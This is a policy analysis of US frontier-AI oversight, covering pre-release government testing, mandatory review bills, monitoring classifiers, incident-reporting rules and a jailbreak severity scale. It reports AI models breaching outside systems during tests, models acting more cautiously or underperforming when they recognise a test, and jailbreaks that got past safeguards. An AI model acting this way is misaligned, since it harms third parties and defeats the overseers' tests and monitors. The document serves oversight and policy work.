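CAISI has the longest public record of this work in the US government. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In spring 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it their models before release (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*), and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. It can bring in experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

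CAISI's position is weak, however, because Congress has never established it in law and its leadership is exposed to politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic equity to run it and lost the job after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware cites. The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

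The June order put the NSA ahead of CAISI. The Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. The NSA can build tests from secret knowledge of how real attackers work, which a civilian body would struggle to match. But Ropes & Gray (2026) point out that a foreign developer may hesitate to hand its model to an American signals intelligence agency, and that its own government may object.

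Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models before launch, by agreement with their developers. In 2024 it worked with CAISI's predecessor on joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The institute cannot delay a launch, but its testers can catch faults that CAISI misses and would be harder for an American administration to pressure. Because the testers are foreign persons, the June letter, as written, required a licence before they could use Fable 5. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described it as unclear whether the new American framework would let developers share models with foreign governments.

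### Voluntary review under the June order

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, and the White House briefed companies on it three days later but did not publish the text. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the fact that documents are unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner wrote.

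Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, the models sit in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part. The government also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the versions they plan to release.

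Test results from an early version of a model may not apply to the finished product, because further training can change both its abilities and its safeguards. But testing a nearly finished model delays sales and leaves the developer less time to correct any serious problems.

The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Those partners then get early access for a period the order does not specify, so a developer that follows the whole sequence could wait much longer than 30 days before selling to the public. The usual description of the scheme as a 30-day review before release omits this second stage. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

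It is unclear who has used the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that AI firms including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the August briefing. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but this does not show that any of them has submitted a model. Without a public list of reviewed models, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have found anything. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, so it may have changed little for companies that already worked with CAISI.

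The secrecy of the rules bothers smaller developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that the large companies have read the rules and their smaller rivals have not. She reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish them. The secrecy does little harm to a small laboratory with an ordinary model, but a company approaching the frontier cannot plan a launch date without knowing whether its model will qualify or what the testers will look for. The White House could publish the deadlines, confidentiality duties and steps of the review, although the benchmark's questions have to stay secret.

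Excluding open-weight models is a more serious flaw if the aim is safety. Nobody can recall these models after release, so testing before launch matters most for them. The administration may have wanted to avoid discouraging open development, but a test that couldn't block a release would discourage it only slightly.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

In June, a government request was enough to limit a model's launch, even though no framework was finished. OpenAI said it had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening GPT-5.6's safeguards, then previewed its plans and the models' capabilities for the government. At the government's request, it released the models on 26 June only to selected partners and told officials who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the number of partner companies at around 20. OpenAI said it would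 keep testing during the preview and expected general release "in the coming weeks".

On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch by OpenAI, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The restriction had lasted 12 days, less than half the 30 that the June order allows. A limited release has advantages as a way to test a model. Partners use the model for ordinary work and may notice faults that laboratory specialists would not think to look for, while few strangers can exploit those faults.

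The process for GPT-5.6 had most of the same gaps as the June suspension. Officials published no standard the model had to meet, no deadline, and no finding when they approved it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the request was voluntary only in name, because OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's models offline. It also argues that an administration could quietly favour political allies when choosing who gets early access. Conner wrote both this article and the October one, so they are not independent assessments. Concern about favouritism extends beyond the left, however. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that a government role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware.

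Public statements cannot prove whether OpenAI felt threatened. It had commercial reasons to cooperate, including its work for the government. But a developer that received such a request two weeks after the June suspension would have been reckless to assume that refusing would have no consequences. Ropes & Gray expected voluntary review to gradually become a standard that companies felt they had to meet, but this happened within the month.

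### Mandatory review and default clearance

Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted a legal duty from the start. On the day Trump signed the executive order, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth" (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*). He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it with Mike Lawler on 10 November, according to MeriTalk.

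Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations and the NSA would do the testing. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. It would have to do so again before releasing a substantial modification. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete the review and could extend it once by another 30.

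MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model. That would make the recommendations conditions for a licence, so developers would need a way to contest any that are impossible or pointless.

The bill also contains a default clearance, a rule that lets the developer launch if the government misses its deadline. American merger law has a similar rule. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, and they may go ahead if officials take no action. Officials can lengthen the wait by demanding more information. Sometimes companies withdraw and resubmit their filing to give officials another 30 days, because they would rather wait than face a lawsuit. An AI developer might do the same for a reviewer whose goodwill it needed, so a review could last longer than the statutory deadline.

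Default clearance, which lets a model launch if the agency misses its review deadline, protects developers from an agency that is slow or underfunded. It also prevents a hostile administration from blocking a model by never finishing the review. The danger is that an unsafe model could be cleared because the deadline passed. A developer could answer questions slowly until then, and the reviews most likely to run late are those of complicated models, which most need testing.

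Congress could reduce both problems with precise rules about the review clock. The clock should start when the developer has supplied every item on a list fixed in advance. Without a fixed list, officials could keep finding something missing and never start the clock. It should pause while the developer owes an answer. If testers have documented a serious fault by day 60, default clearance should allow release only to vetted partners until the testers finish. If the agency has found no such fault and has merely fallen behind, it should lose its chance to delay the launch.

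### What 30 or 60 days cost

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a model spends a median of about seven weeks at the top of its capability index. Thirty days is 61 percent of that period, and the bill's maximum of 60 days is 122 percent. A developer that waited the full 60 days while its competitors kept launching would typically lose its whole lead. Under the June order, 30 days with the government followed by a partner phase as long as GPT-5.6's would take 42 days, or 86 percent of the period.

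These figures overstate the loss for two reasons. If the rule covers every leading developer, they all launch later and their order stays much the same, so the lost lead matters mainly against developers outside the rule, such as Chinese companies. The review can also overlap with the developer's own work. If a company spends the last 21 days before launch on safety tests and the NSA starts its review on the first of those days, a 30-day review delays the launch by only nine days, or 18 percent of the seven weeks, and a 60-day review delays it by 39 days, or 80 percent.

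Delaying a model's launch for review harms users, apart from any effect on competition between developers. Security teams could have used the better model to repair their software during the review, and attackers who have another model will not wait for the review to end.

The June suspension restricted Fable 5 for 18 days. A compulsory 30-day wait with no overlap would delay sales of every covered model for longer than that, even if each review prevented a suspension. A day lost after launch does more harm, because customers have built products around the model and lose them without warning. Even so, the case for mandatory review has to rest on the attacks and accidents that testing prevents rather than on saving developers' time, and nobody has a good estimate of how many of these it prevents.

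Opponents also worry about a backlog. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, counting substantial modifications. A team that reviews one model at a time and spends 30 days on each can finish about 12 of the 20. Default clearance would let the other eight launch without a finished review. Two teams could keep up, but if every review took 60 days, the agency would need four. It would also need spare capacity, because rivals often launch within days of each other.

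Gottheimer replies in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that "This isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". The fixed review period and single extension do address the fear of an endless queue. But if testers fell behind, models would launch untested, which is better for developers but worse for everyone else. Only more testers would prevent both delays and untested launches. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations in under three years, which suggests that the volume is manageable, though those evaluations were not necessarily as thorough as a 30-day NSA review. A sensible bill would fund the testing teams before the duty took effect and let the NSA give minor updates a shorter check.

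### Independent private evaluators

Private testing firms could supply some of that capacity. They can usually hire faster and pay more than an agency, and a developer could choose among several. They would also be less exposed to the kind of political pressure that cost Burns his job. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer accepts that these firms can help developers but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

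He is probably right about clearances where the test itself draws on secrets, as with the NSA's benchmark, but skilled jailbreakers need no secret information to attack a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass as employees of a private customer. His point about capacity is stronger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the necessary evaluation methods and a body of certified assessors do not yet exist and will take years to build. It adds that a federal law could displace state rules before the testers meant to replace those rules are ready.

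Most American proposals have private evaluators audit the company rather than test each model before launch. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed firms would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. Illinois has adopted the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies (2026). An annual audit can reveal that a developer habitually skips its own tests. But if a model launches the week after an audit, newer models may surpass it several times before the next one.

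The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September takes a similar approach. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document in which six companies promise audits and third-party evaluations. In December, the companies gave themselves until the end of the month to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

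An auditor whom the developer hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an alternative, a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Lawfare compares it to FINRA, the self-regulatory organization that American brokerage firms fund and the government oversees. Firms would pay the body collectively and could not dismiss a strict examiner, although funding it would still give them influence over it. Lawfare notes that allied countries may be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as an international authority.

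Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, with "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic plans to give them desks, badges and laptops, and Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to New Jersey 101.5. Evaluators who watch a model throughout its development can raise problems months before launch, which would shorten or remove the final wait before release. They could also examine models the company never intends to sell. However, a company could end the arrangement when it became inconvenient, unless a law protected the evaluators' access and let them report to a regulator.

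The best arrangement would probably have government testers run the capability tests that need classified knowledge, while licensed private evaluators attack the safeguards and check the developer's own results. A public official would make any decision to delay a launch, because a company should not lose millions of dollars a day on a recommendation from a competitor's contractor. This would also spare private firms the political responsibility for clearing a dangerous model.

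### What testing cannot show

Anthropic says Fable 5 went through thousands of hours of red-teaming before launch. Officials phoned the company about a bypass three days after the release. The anonymous source who spoke to Reuters said the government had helped test the model and had approved it. If so, the model was suspended even though it had passed a government review before launch.

Careful testing can still miss weaknesses that the public later finds, because the public has more time to look. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of 200 million users spent an hour trying to break it, they would spend 2,000 hours in total, comparable to a large pre-launch programme. Attackers also share what they find, so a method that took one person a month to discover can spread to thousands of others in an afternoon.

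Testers cannot rule out successful attacks just because all of their own attempts failed. If they make 3,000 independent attempts and none gets through, they can be about 95 percent confident that the success rate is below one in 1,000. At a rate just under that, 10,000 attempts would still produce almost ten successes on average. The estimate also holds only if attackers use the same mix of methods as the testers. A new kind of jailbreak may work nearly every time, and more testing with old methods would not reveal it.

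Testers should therefore report which methods they used and how much effort and money they spent, rather than a plain pass or fail. A finding such as "Three experts failed to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours" is useful to an official deciding how to launch a model, whereas no test can establish that "the model is safe." A regulator that treats clearance as a guarantee will also be tempted to overreact when someone finds the first bypass.

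Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Many test scenarios look artificial, and a capable model can notice signs such as an invented company, a conveniently placed password or a task with an obvious moral. If it then acts more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, the test will make it look safer than it is. It might also perform below its real ability in a capability test. This matters a great deal when testers want to know what an autonomous agent will do without supervision, but less when they are looking for jailbreaks, because they judge those attempts by what they can get the model to produce.

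Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for instance by replaying real tasks or connecting the model to working software, but more realistic tests are harder to keep separate from real systems.

### Keeping the tests contained

The July break-in at Hugging Face began in an OpenAI evaluation. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported, and by 10 September CBS News was covering a fourth hacking incident. These tests harmed people who had no part in them. A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities without setting rules for how to conduct it could cause more of these accidents.

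A testing rule needs to require containment. Testers should run hacking evaluations on networks that have no internet access or can reach only a short list of approved addresses. Before they start, someone other than the person who built the environment should try to break out of it. Staff should watch long runs as they happen and have the authority to stop them. If a model reaches an outside system, the tester should warn that system's owner within hours and keep the logs. Tests need the tightest limits when the tester has deliberately removed the safeguards that would normally make the model refuse.

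These precautions cost money and slow the work, and complete isolation makes some tests less informative because testers cannot observe how an agent would behave on the internet. Testers can recover much of the realism by building copies of common websites and services inside the closed network, but this is expensive. If a test requires a live connection, the owners of every system the model is meant to interact with should agree beforehand.

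The American commitment closest to these containment duties is in the accord. CNA reports that the signatories promised to announce, by 31 December, a process for internal controls meant to keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The commitment is voluntary and covers only the companies. Under a mandatory law, the NSA, CAISI and private evaluators would run the same dangerous tests, often on versions without safeguards, so the containment duties should apply to them too.

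## Watching a model after launch and reporting incidents

A pre-launch test examines one version of a model, with one set of safeguards, using attacks the testers know. All of these change after launch. Users invent and share new jailbreaks, and they connect the model to email accounts, payment systems and factory software that no tester tried. Developers also keep adjusting the safeguards. Fable 5 launched on 9 June and returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

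Post-launch monitoring means watching how people use and misuse a released model, and collecting reports of faults and incidents. The developer does most of this work because it runs the servers and can see the traffic. A regulator has to decide how much monitoring to require, which findings the developer must report, and how quickly.

### What each kind of monitoring can detect

Live classifiers check requests and answers during the conversation, so they can stop a harmful answer before the user reads it. They work best on requests that look dangerous on their own. But a successful jailbreak usually triggers no alert, because the classifier failed to recognize it.

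Later review of stored conversations can find some of what the classifiers missed. A reviewer who looks at a month of one user's questions may notice that 40 harmless-looking ones add up to a plan for an attack. The developer can also search old conversations for a newly discovered jailbreak and see who else used it. Both checks are limited to conversations the developer still has, and Anthropic keeps those with Fable 5 for 30 days. If a researcher reported a jailbreak on 1 August, Anthropic could search back to 2 July. It could not find an attacker who had used the same jailbreak in June unless it had already set those conversations aside.

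In account checks, the developer looks at the customer instead of the text. Several accounts that share a payment card, or open within minutes of each other and ask similar questions, may belong to one group, and the developer can ban them all. These checks fail against stolen accounts. The developer also learns little about people who reach the model through another company's product, because it sees only that company's account.

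Outsiders find faults that none of these methods reveal. A bug bounty rewards them for telling the developer about a fault instead of selling or publishing it. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where many companies run bounties, for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks. Such programmes attract people with unusual skills whom the developer would not have thought to hire. They have less effect on professional criminals, who may earn more by using a jailbreak than by reporting it. Senator Warner's proposed ban on software that bypasses AI safety controls could deter honest researchers unless it exempts those who report what they find.

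An incident-reporting system needs staff to read the reports. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. This is narrower than watching all of Fable 5's traffic, but it addresses a problem from June, when officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company's chief executive was reachable and what officials had told the company. A staffed channel gives officials someone to contact on a Friday evening. It also leaves a record of when a report arrived and what evidence came with it.

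The same trick often works on several models, but a report to one company may not help the others. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, offered by Deborah Ross of North Carolina, would have NIST, in consultation with CISA, run a programme to support the voluntary reporting, collection and tracking of AI flaws. A shared collection would let developers learn from flaws found in each other's models. It would also attract thieves, so NIST would have to guard the details of unfixed flaws.

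Threat intelligence is information about particular attackers, such as the internet addresses and malicious software a hacking group uses. Police, security companies and other AI developers often learn of a campaign before the developer whose model the attackers are using. Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports with officials before publishing them. Threat intelligence and outside reports are almost the only ways to monitor an open-weight model, because its developer doesn't see what people do with downloaded copies.

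### Why most alarms are false

Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless requests. As an invented example, suppose users send a model 100 million requests a day and one in 100,000 is malicious. The classifier flags 95 percent of malicious requests (its hit rate) and 0.1 percent of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

| Invented example | Requests a day | Alarms a day |
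|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | 99,999 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 100,949 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are real. A perfect hit rate would barely raise that share, because it would add only 50 real alarms to the 950. Halving the false-alarm rate would roughly double the share, but only to about 2 percent.

If staff spent two minutes on each alarm, they would need about 3,400 hours a day, or about 420 people on eight-hour shifts. A developer would more likely run a second, slower classifier on the flagged requests. If it kept 90 percent of the real alarms and 2 percent of the false ones, staff would have about 2,850 to read, of which 30 percent would be real. A dozen people could do that. But the two classifiers together would miss 145 of the 1,000 malicious requests. The calculation also assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, but the second classifier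 will often flag the same harmless requests as the first.

Counting alarms per account can help more. An attacker who sends 20 malicious requests in a day would set off about 19 alarms. An ordinary user who sends 20 harmless requests would have about a one in a million chance of setting off three if false alarms were random, but they aren't. A security engineer looking for weaknesses in her own company's software may set off several in a morning, and an account rule that bans her would cut off one of the people the model was supposed to help.

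The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the blocked request. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so most users lose some quality instead of getting no answer. That is a reasonable compromise for someone fixing a web page, but it is worse for a defender who needed the stronger model to find a flaw before an attacker did.

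Storage affects far more people than blocking does. In the invented example, 30 days of retention means three billion stored requests, of which 30,000 are malicious. The rest include medical questions, legal problems and unpublished code. A thief could steal them, a court could demand them, and a curious employee could read them. Keeping everything for a year would help investigators with slow cases but would mean storing about 12 times as many requests.

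A better rule would set different retention periods for different records. Developers could delete most conversations after 30 days, keep flagged ones longer, and limit who may read those. They could keep the connection logs of autonomous agents for a year. A log showing that an agent contacted a hospital's server at 3 am contains much less private information than a conversation, and an investigator would want it first.

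### Triggers, deadlines and recipients

No regulator could use 100,000 alarms a day, so reporting rules apply to incidents, which are fewer and more serious. The American and European rules differ in what counts as an incident, when the reporting deadline starts to run and who receives the report.

| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from unauthorized access to weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case |
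| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | 72 hours | State AI office |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
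| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Resistance to shutdown; concealment from monitoring; loss of control; unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days from awareness | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| House Democrats' request | Misalignment and safety incidents | 48 hours from detection | Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Unauthorized access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; a model's deception of its developer that raises catastrophic risk | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Commerce Department; law enforcement in the 24-hour case |

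California's reporting triggers are the narrowest of the American ones. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. This is the better approach because a model that escapes without hurting anyone can reveal the same weakness as one that injures or kills someone. The commentary adds that the bill's June draft would have given developers 15 days to report instead of 72 hours.

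Most of these rules would probably not have required anyone to report the event that led to the June suspension. Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but nobody stole the weights and neither side has claimed that the bypass injured anyone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closest to covering it, since it defines loss of control as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A jailbroken model arguably does that whenever it obeys an attacker. But the bill exempts structured testing, which may include what Amazon's researchers were doing. A regulator that wants jailbreaks reported needs a separate trigger for them, based on severity so that developers don't have to report every minor one.

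Short deadlines are a burden because in the first two days a developer may not know whether it is dealing with a break-in, a faulty log or an employee's mistake, and its best engineers should be containing the problem instead of writing to officials. Under the European code, the developer sends a brief first report, then updates, then a final report after it has resolved the incident. An American law could similarly allow 72 hours for a notice of a few lines and several weeks for the explanation.

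The Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is too slow for the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. If she relied on the developer's report, she might not learn that she had grounds for an order until two weeks after the emergency began.

House Democratic committee leaders asked for the fastest reports in an October letter to five frontier developers. Zoe Lofgren of the House science committee announced the letter in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Among other things, it asked about misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The request has no legal force, and a company could decide for itself what counts as an incident. But Democrats will control the committees from January, and the National Law Review expects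 them to demand documents and testimony. A company that ignored the letter might later be subpoenaed to explain why.

### When the developer does not know

A 48-hour deadline achieves little if the developer takes months to notice the incident. In September, ten House members from both parties wrote that OpenAI had been unaware of the Hugging Face break-in for roughly a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They argued that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting". In a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, the Office of Rep. Casar said that Anthropic had failed for months to detect three intrusions by its models. The deadlines in the table that run from discovery, awareness or detection would not have started until the developers noticed these incidents.

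The July FRONTIER Act is a little stricter about this. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the reporting clock starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer could not delay the clock until it finished an investigation, but it could keep the clock from starting by not looking at its logs.

Trahan's November revision goes further, adding near misses and a "should have known" standard. Suppose, for example, that a monitoring system flags an odd connection on 1 August. An analyst opens the alert on 20 August and confirms the next day that a model has broken into a hospital's server. Under the Kill Switch Act, the report would be due on 5 September. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would probably run from 20 August, when the analyst saw the evidence. Under a "should have known" standard, officials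 could argue that a competent developer would have read the alert on 2 August and that the report was more than two weeks late.

That seems unfair, because there were 100,000 other alarms that day and the real one looks obvious only after the event. Officials should therefore judge whether the developer had a sensible way to sort its alarms and followed it, rather than penalize it for every alarm it ranked too low. The standard could also tempt developers to keep fewer logs, since a company can't easily know what it never recorded. Congress would have to combine the standard with a minimum duty to keep records, or the most careful developers would face the greatest legal risk.

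Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't, such as an agent that obtains a password for an outside system and stops before using it. They are more common than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. In American aviation, pilots have long reported their own mistakes to NASA in return for limited protection from penalties. AI developers would need similar protection, because otherwise their lawyers would define "near miss" as narrowly as possible. A monthly summary would be enough for most near misses, but developers should report any that exposed an unrepaired fault by the same deadline as an incident.

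### The Medicare portal case

A 2026 incident involved OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal was accessed in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the government received a report on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, OpenAI learned of the access 32 to 91 days after it happened, and the government received the report 10 to 40 days later.

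This comparison assumes that every rule applied and that the access was a reportable incident. Counting from 31 August, a 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 2 September and a 72-hour deadline on 3 September, so OpenAI would have missed both by at least a week. It would also have missed the European code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. It would have met the 15-day deadline in California's law and the Kill Switch Act if it had first learned of the access on or after 26 August. A company could therefore comply with a 15-day rule even though the affected government heard nothing for more than two months after the access.

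The assumption that the access was reportable may not hold. Under California's law, a loss of control without death or injury would not be reportable. The Kill Switch Act would exclude the access if it happened during structured testing. The July FRONTIER Act would cover it if it amounted to a loss of control, even during a test.

None of these reporting deadlines would have shortened the gap between June and August. A "should have known" standard might have, if records from June showed the access clearly enough for a competent developer to notice it. But at least 32 days passed before OpenAI knew, and a developer that deleted everything after 30 days would no longer have had those records. This is another reason to keep agents' connection logs for longer than conversations.

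The reports would also have gone to the wrong place. The July FRONTIER Act sends them to the Commerce Department, and California's law to a state office. Neither generally requires the developer to notify the owner of the system its model entered, who is best able to change passwords, look for missing data and warn patients. Every reporting law should add that duty, with a deadline in hours and no exception for owners abroad. The owner needs this information even while lawyers are still arguing about whether the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

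### Evaluators inside the company

Independent evaluators could also check the monitoring itself. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would have access throughout the year, so they could examine a model after launch as well as before. They might notice problems that an outside agency waiting for reports would miss, such as a team that has stopped reading its alerts or managers who keep classing similar events as minor.

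A few evaluators can't read all the traffic of a model with millions of users, but they can check how the company handles its alarms. If they re-examined 300 randomly chosen alarms that staff had dismissed and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of all dismissals were mistakes. If staff dismiss 100,000 alarms a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 mistakes daily. The evaluators would therefore also need to concentrate on the dangerous categories, such as agents that contact systems outside their task.

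The licensed firms that would assess very large developers under the FRONTIER Act could provide a legal version of this oversight. Their assessment would be "ongoing" and cover both internal and public use of a model. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says these verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier would have to report at least every six months and describe any limits on its access. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften the conclusions first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

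The bill does not require the verifier to work on site. It could meet the six-month minimum with periodic visits and miss most of what happens in between. Evaluators embedded at the developer would see more but might grow too friendly with the staff. American bank regulators rotate the examiners stationed at the largest banks for this reason. AI evaluators could also serve fixed terms, and a law could bar them from working for the developer for a year or two afterwards.

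Their presence could also settle some disputes about what a developer knew. If an evaluator tells a manager in writing that a model may have entered an outside system, the reporting period should start that day, whether or not the company agrees. The evaluator should send a copy to the regulator so the company cannot later deny receiving the warning.

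## Judging how serious a reported safeguard bypass is

A regulator that learns of a jailbreak has to decide whether it is serious enough to justify suspending the model. Skilled testers find jailbreaks quickly, so the existence of one can't be enough. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. The US government did not suspend GPT-5.5, but two months later it suspended Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. Both decisions could be right, because a narrow jailbreak of a very capable model may do more harm than a universal jailbreak of a weaker one. But in June the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure that harm.

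### The comparison test

Anthropic judged the Amazon report by asking whether attackers could get the same results without jailbreaking Fable 5. A jailbreak's capability gain is the difference between what it offers attackers and what they already have. Suspending Fable 5 takes little away from attackers if a free scanner or another company's model would give them the same results, but it may prevent attacks if nothing else would.

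By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

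If these results are right, the reported findings gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published only a summary, without the number of attempts each model needed or how much help it got. Suppose Fable 5 finds a flaw in nine out of ten attempts and an older model finds it in one out of 100. Both "could" find it, but an attacker searching thousands of programs would much prefer Fable 5. Help also matters, because telling a model which file contains the flaw removes the hardest part of the search.

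The comparison also covered only the results in Amazon's report, and the same technique might have unlocked more. An experiment could settle whether the technique gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, as officials reportedly claimed and Anthropic denied. Testers would collect hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and no generally available model can, then give them to Fable 5 while using the bypass. If Fable 5 failed all 60 tasks in a set of that size, the testers could be about 95 percent confident that the bypass worked on fewer than 5 percent of such tasks. If it completed most of them, the officials would be right. Anthropic's announcement does not describe a test like this.

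The government has published no comparison of its own, and five senators were still asking for its technical evaluations in August. Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, but testing their strength does not show what this bypass gave an attacker. The same limit applies to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. Fable 5's safeguards held in that test, but FAR.AI did not examine Amazon's report. Techzine agreed with Anthropic in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

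### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The comparison test became the first of the scale's four scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
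| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

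Capability gain is how much hacking ability a jailbreak gives the attacker, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that takes weeks of careful prompting but produces an attack few experts could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable results lower the capability gain. If the model reports 100 flaws and only five are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those five.

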